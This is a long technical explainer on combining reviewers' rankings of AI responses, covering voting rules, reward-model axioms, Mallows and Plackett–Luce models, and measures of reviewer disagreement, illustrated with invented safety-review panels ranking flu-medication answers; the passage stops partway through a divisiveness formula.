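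Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the consensus order of two responses depends only on how reviewers order those two. Borda violates this in the flu case, where adding responses changes the consensus order of the existing ones even though no reviewer reorders them. If the panel had ranked only A, B and C, B would get 5 points and C would get 4. Adding the whisky response changes the scores to 10 and 13, which moves C ahead of B. If two more responses, recommending brandy and rum, were added and every reviewer placed them straight after the whisky response, it would also overtake B, by 22 points to 20.

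This could easily happen with AI responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model asked the same thing repeatedly tends to produce many versions of a few answers, so the number of near-copies on the list depends partly on the sampling. One remedy they describe is to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, though this requires a definition of "close".

Kemeny is steadier because removing the first or last response in its ranking never changes the order of the rest, although removing one from the middle can. With the seven reviewers above, Kemeny puts A ahead of C, but if B is removed, C beats A by 4 votes to 3.

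The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more responses can meet four conditions unless it copies the preferences of one fixed reviewer, whatever the others think. The conditions are that the rule accepts every possible set of rankings, always returns an ordering, and satisfies both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Every rule that takes account of more than one reviewer must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, and most give up independence.

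Kemeny is a strong candidate among the remaining rules. In 1978 Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that it is the only rule that treats all responses alike, satisfies reinforcement and meets a version of Condorcet's majority requirement. They dismissed squared Kemeny because it fails the majority requirement. Lederer and colleagues replaced that requirement with proportional shares for panels that contain two rankings, added a technical condition that a large enough group can always decide the result, and proved that only squared Kemeny then qualifies. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on whether a bare majority should win every disputed pair or only a proportional share of them.

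### How hard the rules are to compute

Borda and Copeland need only counting. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on every long list, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The problem is NP-hard even with only four rankings to combine, as Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation*.

For the panels here, a computer can find the Kemeny ranking by checking every possible ordering of the responses. Four responses have 24 orderings and five have 120, so the check is instant. Ten responses have about 3.6 million, which is still manageable. The number of reviewers hardly affects the computing time, because Kemeny totals depend only on the votes for each pair.

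Even for a long list, such as 50 models, no search is necessary if the pairwise majorities contain no cycle, because they already give the Kemeny ranking. If there is a cycle, dynamic programming can find the exact answer by finding the best order for every subset of the list, working from small subsets to large ones. For 20 responses, that means solving about a million subsets instead of checking 2.4 quintillion orderings. Integer programming, which treats the order of each pair as a yes-or-no choice and forbids cycles, can handle many lists that are too long for dynamic programming.

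Approximate methods are faster still. Pick-A-Perm returns the ranking of a randomly chosen reviewer, and its total distance is on average at most twice the smallest possible. Minimizing Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each response moves between rankings, also keeps the total distance within a factor of two of the smallest possible, and a method close to Borda keeps it within a factor of five. Alimi and colleagues developed a fast way to update a consensus as new rankings arrive, and found that it came much closer to the best footrule result than the theory guarantees.

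A factor-of-two guarantee allows very different rankings. The best total for the split panel is 8, so any ranking with a total of up to 16 meets the guarantee. ABCD, ACBD and ACDB all qualify, so the double dose (B) could come second, third or last. There is no good reason to accept an approximation for a short list of safety responses.

### Six methods on 15,000 rankings

The choice of rule would matter less if the rules usually agreed in practice. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, February 2026) reports a large comparison testing whether a model trained on the preferences of a demographically representative panel better reflects public values. The comparison included the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and four variants of it trained on human preferences from a public dataset called PRISM. One variant used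 all 1,394 raters, and another reweighted them to resemble US adults. A third used a US subset that came with the dataset, and the fourth used 145 raters drawn by a lottery with demographic quotas.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that an earlier project had collected from the US public. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question from best to worst. It did this five times per question, with the answers reshuffled each time, for a total of 15,000 rankings.

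Sana and colleagues combined the rankings with six methods: Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley–Terry, the Mallows model and Plackett–Luce. Plackett–Luce extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings by treating each one as a series of choices of the best remaining item. Their text lists only the other five methods as agreeing, but the published scores show that Plackett–Luce agreed too. It gave the lottery panel 0.375, the US subset 0.113, the reweighted version 0.071, the full dataset 0.026 and the starting model −0.584, the same order that the other five produced. It also matched them for two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

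Six matching results are weaker evidence than they look, because the study in effect compared only four methods. The Mallows model takes the Kemeny ranking as its centre, so those two methods could hardly have given different rankings. The score that Sana and colleagues call Copeland subtracts losses from wins across all the individual comparisons, instead of counting majority victories, which makes it the Borda score on another scale. For instance, the lottery panel's average Borda score of 2.459 out of 4 is its 61.5% win rate multiplied by four.

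The bigger limitation is that all the rankings came from repeated calls to one AI judge, GPT-5.2. Sana and colleagues report an average "inter-judge" correlation of 0.776 between rankings for the same question, which measures how consistently GPT-5.2 ranks the same responses. At that level, two calls disagreed about how to order roughly one pair of responses in nine.

The rankings varied much more from question to question. Sana and colleagues give the spread of their fitted Mallows model as φ = 0.219. The win rates they report are mostly between 50% and 65%, which fits this value only if a larger φ means closer agreement. On the scale used here, where 1 means that all rankings are equally likely, their value would be about 0.80. A typical ranking would then reverse about four of the ten pairs in the consensus. Most of this spread probably comes from different models doing better on different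 questions.

A divided human panel is different because the same people oppose each other over the same response. The study's judges were not divided in this way, so it provides little evidence about whether these rules would agree on a divided panel. Borda and Kemeny can produce different rankings with only nine reviewers and four flu answers.

### Which axioms preference training meets

Training a reward model on reviewers' votes applies a voting rule, even if the developer never chose one. If the model could score each response independently, standard Bradley–Terry training on every vote would rank responses in Borda order, which satisfies unanimity but not Condorcet consistency. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label, which changes the ranking to Copeland's.

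For the split panel, training on all nine votes ranks C above B, and training on majority labels reverses that order. This apparently minor choice in data preparation therefore decides whether the double dose scores above or below harmless advice.

Xiao and colleagues favour training on majority labels. They test training methods against four axioms, which are unanimity, Condorcet consistency and two other majority axioms. One of these two requires the consensus to rank a response first if more than half the panel does. The other, pairwise majority consistency, requires the consensus to match the majority preference on every pair of responses whenever those preferences form an ordering. Standard training on several people's full rankings guarantees only unanimity, while training on majority labels satisfies all four axioms.

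They also offer an explanation for why standard training works well despite failing so many axioms. They argue that developers usually pay only one person to label each pair. Training on such data does satisfy Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

That is true but not very reassuring, because the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. Suppose a developer assigns each pair in the split panel to a reviewer drawn at random. B beats both C and D only 31% of the time. About 25% of the time, the labels form a cycle that no reviewer believes, in which B is safer than C, C is safer than D, and D is safer than B. A model trained to reproduce these labels can still misrepresent the nine reviewers.

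Real reward models are also more constrained than this analysis assumes. They compute scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three responses have a single numerical feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that value, so it can never put the middle one first, even if every reviewer does.

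*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard training of a linear reward model can violate unanimity, meaning that the model can score response Y above response X even though every reviewer prefers X. This can happen even when each reviewer's own ranking fits a linear model. The proof covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar training objectives.

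Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use an example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* to explain how this can happen. The example needs only one reviewer. Each response has two features, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). The reviewer weights the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 1. The scores are therefore 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the reviewer prefers a to c and c to b.

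Suppose we fit a model with two weights whose squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mostly in the first feature. Training loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on that feature, with weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. The model then scores c at about −0.09 and b at 0, which reverses the reviewer's choice between them.

Real training may not limit the weights this way, but disagreement has a similar effect. When reviewers split on a pair, a large score gap in either direction conflicts with someone's vote, so training keeps the weights small. Long or frequent differences between responses then take up most of the available weight, which can leave too little for a small difference that everyone cares about.

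A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the failure to reward models built from polynomials of any fixed degree, and to simple neural networks of any fixed width with suitable limits on their parameters. Their polynomial example needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Most of this theory also assumes fixed features, whereas large reward models usually learn theirs during training.

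In Hollender and Kraiczy's polynomial example, the two responses that everyone ranks in the same order have almost identical features in the model. Safety reviewers see such pairs. Two flu answers could match word for word except that one warns that the sachet contains paracetamol. All nine reviewers might prefer the one with the warning, even though the two answers' features barely differ.

One proposed repair, by Ge and colleagues, is a version of Copeland for linear models. It satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, provided that each reviewer's ranking fits a linear model. Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data. They prove that linear models recover unanimity if the differences between compared responses are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real collections of responses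 are unlikely to be that even, but the result suggests deliberately collecting more pairs that differ in small, important ways.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that reviewers' rankings fit the model. They let each response's score depart from the linear formula and search for the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. If the majorities form a cycle, they discard enough majority preferences to break it but keep every unanimous one. These adjustments exist only for responses in the training data, so the linear formula alone has to score new responses. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the formula's mistakes. On one real dataset with individual reviewers' labels, this version's linear formula violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

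Some violations in that count matter more than others. Reversing a unanimous preference is hard to defend, but a reward model that went against the split panel's 5–4 majority for B over C would score C's harmless advice above B's double dose.

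## Fitting a model of the spread around the consensus

The Kemeny ranking is the ordering closest to a panel's rankings, but it doesn't show how close that is. To measure this, statisticians treat the reviewers' rankings as scattered around a central ranking, much as repeated measurements scatter around an average. A popular model of this kind, from a 1957 paper by Colin Mallows, has a central ranking and one number for the spread, the dispersion φ. At φ = 0 every reviewer submits the central ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

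### From mistakes on pairs to a whole ranking

In *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, Lu and Boutilier (2014) derive the model from an idea the Marquis de Condorcet had in 1785. Suppose four responses have a correct order. A reviewer compares each of the six pairs separately and gets each one wrong with the same probability p, below one half. If the six answers form a ranking, the reviewer submits it. If they contain a cycle, the reviewer starts again.

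A ranking at Kendall distance d from the correct one has d wrong pairs and 6 − d right ones, so the chance of producing it in one attempt is:

p^d × (1 − p)^(6 − d) = (1 − p)^6 × (p / (1 − p))^d

The first factor on the right is the same for every ranking. Dropping it, and writing φ for p / (1 − p), gives the Mallows model:

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

Each extra reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ. The normalising constant Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

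Nobody needs to list all the rankings to find Z. A method called repeated insertion, which Lu and Boutilier credit to Jean-Paul Doignon and colleagues, builds a ranking by adding the responses one at a time in the central order. Start with A. B can go behind A, with weight 1, or ahead of A, with weight φ because this reverses one pair. C can go last (weight 1), jump over one response (φ) or jump over two (φ²). D has four possible places, with weights 1, φ, φ² and φ³. There is exactly one way to build each ranking, and its weights multiply to φ^d. Adding the weights at each step and multiplying the sums therefore gives:

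Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × (1 + φ + φ² + φ³)

For m responses, Z is the product of (1 + φ + … + φ^(j−1)) for j from 1 to m.

### The same fit for both panels

If n reviewers judge independently, the probability of all their rankings together is the product of the separate probabilities. With T for their total distance from the centre:

P(all n rankings) = φ^T / Z^n

Z is the same for every centre, so the choice of centre affects the probability only through T. Since φ is less than 1, the probability is highest when T is smallest. The Kemeny ranking minimises T, so it is the most likely centre.

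Once the centre is fixed, the likeliest φ is the one that makes the model's expected distance equal to the panel's average distance. For four responses:

T / n = φ/(1 + φ) + (φ + 2φ²)/(1 + φ + φ²) + (φ + 2φ² + 3φ³)/(1 + φ + φ² + φ³)

The three terms are the average numbers of responses that B, C and D each jump over during insertion. Nothing else about the rankings enters the equation. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) proves that all orderings that tie as the Kemeny ranking give the same φ.

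Both invented panels have nine reviewers and a total distance of 8 from ABCD, so the average distance is 8/9, or about 0.889. The expected distance is 0.64 at φ = 0.2 and 0.97 at φ = 0.3, and it matches the average at about φ = 0.275 for both panels. In Condorcet's account, this corresponds to a reviewer who gets 22% of the separate comparisons wrong.

| Distance from ABCD | Number of rankings | Probability of each | Reviewers predicted | Split panel | Scattered panel |
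|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42.3% | 3.8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 11.6% | 3.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2% | 1.4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 15 | under 1% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The model also assigns exactly the same probability, about 1 in 70 million, to both sets of nine rankings. A developer comparing the panels by φ or by how well the model fits would see no difference.

The scattered panel's counts by distance are close to the prediction, but the split panel has nobody at distance 1, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the model were right. All four of the split panel's reviewers at distance 2 also submitted the same ranking. With φ at 0.275, the chance that at least four of nine reviewers would submit the same ranking at that distance is about 1 in 1,700.

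### Simulating reviewers and predicting votes

Repeated insertion is also the practical way to simulate reviewers. Condorcet's procedure would work, but at this φ about 45% of the attempts on four responses would end in a cycle, whereas insertion always produces a ranking. Dividing each weight by the total for its step turns the weights into probabilities. B goes behind A 78% of the time, C goes behind both 74% of the time, and D goes behind all three 73% of the time, so the chance of ABCD is the product of these, 42%. To get the pharmacists' ranking, ACDB, the simulation must insert B behind A, C between A and B, and D between C and B. The chance of this is 0.784 × 0.204 × 0.201, or 3.2%.

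The model also predicts how often a reviewer will put two responses in the same order as the centre. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give a formula that depends only on φ and on how far apart the two responses are. It is equivalent to the following, where k is the number of places between their positions in the central ranking:

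P(same order as the centre) = (k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k)

With φ = 0.275, the probability that a reviewer orders a pair as the consensus does is 78% for neighbours, 90% for responses two places apart and 96% for A and D. Nine reviewers should therefore split about 7–2 on neighbouring pairs, 8–1 on pairs two places apart and 9–0 on A and D. The scattered panel's votes closely match this: 6–3, 7–2 and 7–2 on neighbours, 8–1 and 9–0 on pairs two places apart, and 9–0 on A and D. The split panel, by contrast, voted 5–4 on both B against C and B against D, and was unanimous on every other pair.

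Comparing these predictions with the actual votes is worthwhile whenever someone fits the model. It takes a few minutes and, unlike φ, shows which response is causing the trouble.

### Reading a value of φ

Nine rankings don't determine φ very precisely. With ABCD as the centre, the usual 95% limits for φ are about 0.13 and 0.51. At the lower limit a reviewer would reverse two neighbouring responses 12% of the time, and at the upper limit 34%.

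The estimate also tends to make a panel look more united than the population it comes from. Many researchers write the model with θ = −ln φ, which rises as agreement rises, and Tang (2018) proves in *Mallows Ranking Models* that the usual estimate of θ is too high on average for a panel of any size. One reason is that the fitted centre is the ordering closest to the panel's rankings, so those rankings are never further from it in total than from the true centre. The error can be large in small panels. If three reviewers came from a population with φ = 0.275, they would all submit the same ranking about 8% of the time, and the fitted φ would then be 0.

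Tang also gives an upper limit on the chance that the fitted centre is wrong. For four responses at this φ, the limit drops below 5% only at about 35 reviewers, and with nine reviewers it is above 100%, so it is useless. The real risk with nine such reviewers is much smaller. They would vote the wrong way on any given pair of neighbouring responses 2.7% of the time, so they would get the full ordering wrong roughly 8% of the time. This calculation assumes a shared centre and independent mistakes, so it doesn't apply to the split panel.

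Different papers use different scales. The same fit for the two panels could appear as φ = 0.275, as θ = 1.29, or, in the software package BayesMallows, as α = 5.16, which is θ times the number of responses. Confusingly, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) use the letter φ for θ in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, as Sana and colleagues apparently did.

The meaning of φ also depends on the length of the list. At φ = 0.275, a typical reviewer reverses about 15% of the pairs in a list of four responses, but only 7% in a list of ten. Boehmer and colleagues found this problem in Spotify's daily charts. The fitted φ was around 0.6 for charts of 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 for charts of 160, although the share of the possible disagreement stayed about the same. They recommend a normalized version, which divides the expected distance by the average distance for random rankings.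 Random rankings of four responses are on average 3 away from the centre, so both panels score 0.30. A developer who has some prompts with four responses and others with ten should compare this number instead of φ.

### What counts as a large disagreement

The Kendall distance counts reversed pairs, but the Mallows model also works with other distances, which weight kinds of change differently. Spearman's footrule adds up the number of places each response moved, and the squared rank difference squares those numbers before adding them. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps, each between any two responses, that turns one ranking into the other. The Hamming distance counts the positions where the two rankings have different responses. Irurozki, Calvo and Lozano (2016), in *PerMallows*, describe the Ulam distance as the number of books someone has to take out and put back elsewhere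 to get a shelf into the new order.

| Change from ABCD | Kendall | Footrule | Squared | Cayley | Hamming | Ulam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap (BACD) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B drops to last (ACDB) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D swap (DBCA) | 5 | 6 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete reversal (DCBA) | 6 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which uses the model to train language models, includes an example that gives the squared rank difference between 123 and 321 as 4. The correct value is 8, because the first and last items each move two places.

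Cayley and Hamming distances are poor choices for safety rankings because they treat swapping the safest response with the riskiest as equal to swapping the top two, although the first change is much more serious. Irurozki and colleagues consider the Cayley, Hamming and Ulam distances more natural in areas such as card shuffling, biology and cryptography. The squared difference gives the most extra weight to large moves, counting a three-place move nine times as much as a one-place move.

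Changing the distance doesn't make φ a good description of the split panel. Measured from each panel's best centre, the total distance is the same for the split and scattered panels under four of the six distances. The totals are 8 for Kendall, 16 for the footrule, 18 for the squared difference and 8 for Cayley. Under the other two, the split panel looks more united than the scattered one, with 12 against 15 for Hamming and 4 against 7 for Ulam. Under Ulam, moving one response is a small change, even when that response is the double dose.

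The distance can change the centre, though. With the squared rank difference, the likeliest centre is the ordering by average position, which is the Borda order. The split panel's centre then becomes ACBD, with C's harmless advice ahead of the double dose. (Squared Kemeny, which squares Kendall distances instead, also returns ACBD.)

With four responses, a computer can find Z for any of these distances by adding up 24 terms, so a developer can choose a distance by what it measures. The usual argument for Kendall is that it has a simple formula for Z, while finding Z for the footrule or the squared difference is NP-hard, but this hardly matters for so few responses. Kendall still seems the best default, because anyone can check a count of reversed pairs against the votes.

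The distance can also be estimated from the data. In *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025) take the number of places each item moves, raise it to a power, and estimate that power together with the centre and the spread. A power of 1 gives the footrule and a power of 2 gives the squared difference. For rankings of American college teams, they estimated a power of about 1.09 in basketball and 0.44 in football. A three-place move therefore adds 3.3 times as much to the distance as a one-place move in basketball, but only 1.6 times as much in football, so large moves are relatively more common in the football rankings.

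Part of their motivation is that a mistake about the top two search results matters more than one about the 91st and 92nd, though both count equally in Kendall's distance. But a distance built from the number of places moved has the same weakness, since swapping two neighbours adds the same amount to the distance anywhere on the list. Nine rankings of four responses are also too few to estimate another parameter. Learning a distance for safety reviews would require pooling many prompts and assuming that reviewers depart from the centre in the same way on all of them.

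### A separate spread at each step

Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci published an extension in 1986 that can treat the top and bottom of a list differently. Their generalized Mallows model describes ranking as a series of choices, in which a reviewer picks the safest response, then the safest of those left, and so on. At each step, the reviewer skips any remaining responses that the central ranking puts ahead of the one chosen. A pharmacist who ranks ACDB around the centre ABCD picks A without skipping anything, then C, skipping B, then D, skipping B again. The number of skips always adds up to the Kendall distance. The generalized model fits a separate φ for each step instead of the ordinary model's single φ.

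Nothing requires the choices to start at the safe end. A reviewer could equally pick the riskiest response first and work upwards. The pharmacist then picks B first, skipping D and C, and makes no further skips. With ABCD as the centre, the nine reviewers' skips are:

| Direction | Split panel, steps 1 to 3 | Scattered panel, steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| From the safest down | 0, 4, 4 | 5, 1, 2 |
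| From the riskiest up | 8, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 4 |

Each row adds up to 8 for each panel, but the panels no longer look alike. When the ranking is built up from the riskiest response, the split panel disagrees only about which response is the riskiest. The fitted values are 0.59 for the first step and 0 for the other two.

The direction can also change the most likely centre. When the model works up from the riskiest response, the split panel's most likely centre is ABCD. When it works down from the safest, the most likely centre is the pharmacists' ranking, ACDB, which makes the nine rankings about 50 times as probable as ABCD does. All nine reviewers match ACDB at the first and third steps, and the model treats the second choice as completely random. So the Kemeny ranking may not be the most likely centre when φ can differ between steps.

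Neither version describes the panel correctly. The version with a random second choice predicts that about three reviewers would put the whisky response second, but none did. The version that starts with the riskiest response predicts that two or three reviewers would name C as the riskiest and only one or two would name B, but four named B and nobody named C. A bigger φ makes mistakes more likely at a step, but the most likely mistake is always to choose the next response in the central order. To describe reviewers who agree with each other on a different answer, the model needs a second central order, which mixture models provide.

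Irurozki and colleagues illustrate the extension with a spread that is tightest at the top of the list, reasoning that disagreements further down matter less. That suits search results, but safety reviewers usually care more about the bottom, so it makes more sense for them to rank the riskiest response first.

### Partial rankings

A reviewer who answers only part of the question can still contribute. The probability of a partial answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with it. Suppose a form asks only for the riskiest response and a reviewer names B. Six rankings put B last, and with centre ABCD and φ = 0.275 their probabilities sum to 5.5%. By the same calculation, a reviewer would name D 73% of the time, C 20% and A 1.5%. The model therefore predicts about half a vote for B from nine reviewers, but the split panel casts four.

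This sum is easy to compute for four responses but impractical for long lists with scattered comparisons. Lu and Boutilier developed a sampler that fills in each person's missing preferences one response at a time, consistent with the preferences that person revealed. The sampler is exact for some common kinds of answer, such as a person's top few choices, and approximate for others.

Both approaches treat a tie as missing information. They treat a reviewer who marks C = D as preferring one response without having revealed which. A developer who wants to distinguish real indifference from a skipped question has to record the difference outside the model.

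### Bayesian fitting and doubt about the centre

The methods so far return one centre and one φ, but don't show how close the runner-up was. A Bayesian fit returns a probability for every possible centre. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the centres and spreads before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the reviewers' rankings. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014) developed such a method in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*. A user can calculate the probability that one item belongs ahead of another in the consensus, which maximum likelihood doesn't readily provide.

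For four responses, the calculation can be done by listing the 24 possible centres. If all centres and all values of φ are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities for the split panel are about 71% for ABCD, 22% for ACBD and 7% for ACDB. For the scattered panel, the probability of ABCD is about 95%. So the Bayesian fit distinguishes the two panels, even though φ doesn't. For the split panel, the probability that the centre ranks C's harmless advice above B's double dose is 29%, which would give a developer a reason to look at B again.

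This doubt doesn't measure how much the reviewers disagree. Suppose 90 reviewers divide in the same proportions, with 50 ranking ABCD and 40 ranking ACDB. The probability that ABCD is the centre rises above 99.99%, even though the reviewers are as divided as before, because a margin of ten votes is very unlikely under the model if the true centre is something else. Adding reviewers removes the doubt about which single centre fits best, but it can't show that a single centre is appropriate.

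Longer lists need software, such as the *BayesMallows* package (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019), which supports all six distances in the table above. It draws many combinations of centre and spread at random, in proportion to their probability. For incomplete data, it alternates between filling in each reviewer's missing preferences and updating the centre and spread. It can also handle a reviewer whose comparisons form a cycle, by assuming that the reviewer has a consistent ranking in mind and gets some comparisons wrong. The package can fit several groups with separate centres. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) removes the need to limit the number of groups in advance.

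This approach can still fail with very small panels. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025), which combines partial rankings of how diseases progress, reports preliminary tests with BayesMallows on the two to four rankings typical of its data. Repeated runs on the same data gave central rankings that hardly agreed, with a Kendall's W of about 0.1, compared with above 0.9 for a Bradley–Terry method. Bradley–Terry was more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since three incomplete rankings may not contain enough information to determine an order. A safety team with so few reviewers would do better to show the separate rankings than to fit any model to them.

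### When to give each response a strength instead

The main alternative, Plackett–Luce, has no central ranking. It gives each response a positive strength w, and a reviewer repeatedly picks from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their strengths. For example:

P(ABCD) = w(A)/(w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B)/(w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C)/(w(C) + w(D))

The logarithm of a strength is the response's Bradley–Terry score.

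Plackett–Luce strengths can show that some gaps between responses are wider than others. If A and B are both fine and C is plainly dangerous, reviewers might split 55–45 on A against B and 95–5 on B against C. Plackett–Luce can represent both splits. The ordinary Mallows model with Kendall distance gives every pair of neighbours in the central ranking the same chance of reversal. But it needs only one number besides that ranking, whereas Plackett–Luce needs three for four responses and another for each response added.

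Fitting Plackett–Luce to the split panel shows two of the model's difficulties. Since all nine reviewers put A first, the best fit makes A's strength infinitely greater than the others', so in practice a developer has to add a prior or a penalty. Among the other three responses, C has 57% of the strength, B 27% and D 16%. The model's most likely ranking is ACBD, with a probability of 36%, although nobody submitted it. The two rankings that reviewers did submit have probabilities of about 21% each.

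On the same nine rankings, Mallows with Kendall distance puts the double dose second, and Plackett–Luce puts it third. Kemeny and Borda disagree in the same way, and fitting a probability model doesn't settle the disagreement. For the scattered panel, both models rank the responses ABCD.

Both models also share an assumption that matters if someone reads the result as the truth about safety: for any two items, a ranking is more likely to have them in the right order than the wrong one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) describes this condition, which holds for Mallows and many models based on noisy scores. In the flu case, five of the nine reviewers have B and C in the wrong order. If those nine are typical, collecting more rankings will make both models more certain about their orderings without revealing the mistake.

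Alimohammadi and Asgari found that their version of Mallows fitted sports rankings better than Plackett–Luce did, but those lists are much longer than a typical set of AI responses, and they used the data to choose the distance. For short lists, the choice of model depends more on what the developer needs. With nine reviewers and four responses, Mallows with Kendall distance is easier to defend, because nine rankings are barely enough to estimate the spread, let alone three strengths. Plackett–Luce is more useful when dozens of people have ranked the same responses, or when the developer needs scores to train a reward model.

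## Measuring how much reviewers disagree, and about which response

A developer with thousands of ranked prompts can't read every ranking, and usually wants a number to help find the prompts that need a closer look. The fitted dispersion φ is unsuitable because it is the same for the split panel and the scattered one. Some better-known measures of agreement are worse, because they are higher for the split panel.

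### One number for the whole panel

The usual choice is Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. It starts from the total of the positions each response received. In the split panel the totals are 9 for A, 26 for B, 23 for C and 32 for D. Nine people ranking at random would produce totals near 22.5 for every response, while a unanimous panel would produce 9, 18, 27 and 36. W squares each total's gap from 22.5, adds up the squares, and divides by the sum for a unanimous panel:

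W (split panel) = 285 / 405 = 0.70

W (scattered panel) = 265 / 405 = 0.65

W depends only on these totals. In the split panel, B's total of 26 comes from five second places and four last places. In the scattered panel, C's total is also 26, but mostly from third places, and the two totals contribute equally to W. A significance test doesn't separate these cases either, because it only checks whether reviewers agree more than they would if they ranked at random. Both panels pass (p < 0.001).

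W also doesn't measure whether the reviewers are right. In the prompt rankings that Chalkidis collected, W was 0.65 among three language models and 0.21 among the people. The models' higher agreement could come from a shared habit.

A second measure is the average Kendall distance between two reviewers' rankings, which is 1.11 in the split panel and 1.50 in the scattered one. The split panel appears to disagree less by this measure because 16 of its 36 pairs of reviewers gave identical rankings.

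The third is the average absolute margin, as a share of the panel. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, call this the agreement index. It is 0.70 for both panels, because each has eight dissenting votes and every dissenting vote lowers the index by the same amount, whichever pair of responses it concerns. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that the index is 0 both when half the reviewers reverse the other half's ranking and when every possible ranking appears equally often.

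None of these three numbers warns a developer that four reviewers put B last.

A whole-panel number can do somewhat better if it measures how unevenly the consensus matches reviewers' rankings. *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues, 2014) uses the standard deviation of the reviewers' distances from the consensus. With ABCD as the consensus, it is 0.99 for the split panel, where five reviewers match the consensus exactly and four are two swaps away, and 0.74 for the scattered panel. This measure correctly scores the split panel higher, but it doesn't identify B as the response reviewers disagree about.

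### Finding the disputed response

The simplest way to locate a dispute is to look at the margins for each pair. In the split panel, B's margin over C and over D is 1, and every other margin is 9. The scattered panel's narrowest margin is 3, between A and B, which are both good answers.

Position counts make the same point more directly:

| Response | Split panel: 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th | Scattered panel: 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th |
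|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 5, 0, 4 | 3, 4, 2, 0 |
| C | 0, 4, 5, 0 | 1, 1, 5, 2 |
| D | 0, 0, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 2, 7 |

No reviewer in the split panel ranked B third. B's ranks form two separate groups, whereas in the scattered panel each response's ranks spread around a single peak.

The variance of a response's position summarizes each row in one number. For B it is 0.99 in the split panel and 0.54 in the scattered one. W doesn't reveal the disagreement about B because it depends only on the sum of the variances. With four responses, W equals 1 minus one-fifth of that sum, so the small variances of A, C and D offset B's large one.

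But a large variance doesn't always mean the ranks form two clumps. C's variance in the scattered panel is 0.77, and if one more reviewer had ranked C first instead of third, it would be 1.11, higher than B's in the split panel. Variance can help a reader choose which rows of counts to read first, but the reader still needs to read them.

### Scores for divisiveness

Researchers who study online voting have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022), people in France chose among 120 policies from that year's presidential candidates, and people in Brazil chose among 67. A policy might land in the middle of the overall ranking because nobody cares about it, or because some people love it and others hate it. Navarrete and colleagues wanted to tell these cases apart without knowing anything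 about the voters.

If the voters' backgrounds are known, divisiveness is easy to calculate as the difference between two groups' win rates. The proposal to restore French border controls won 65% of its comparisons among right-leaning participants and 27% among left-leaning ones, so its divisiveness is 38 points. A developer who had recorded reviewers' occupations could compare pharmacists with everyone else in the same way.

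Without such records, the choices themselves can define the groups. To score B, take another response, say C, and divide the panel into those who put B ahead of C and those who put it behind. Compare B's average Borda score in the two groups, do the same with every other response in C's place, and average the gaps. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, add a weight for the size of the groups:

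divisiveness of X = average over every other response Y of (4 × p × (1 − p))^α × |s₁ − s₂|

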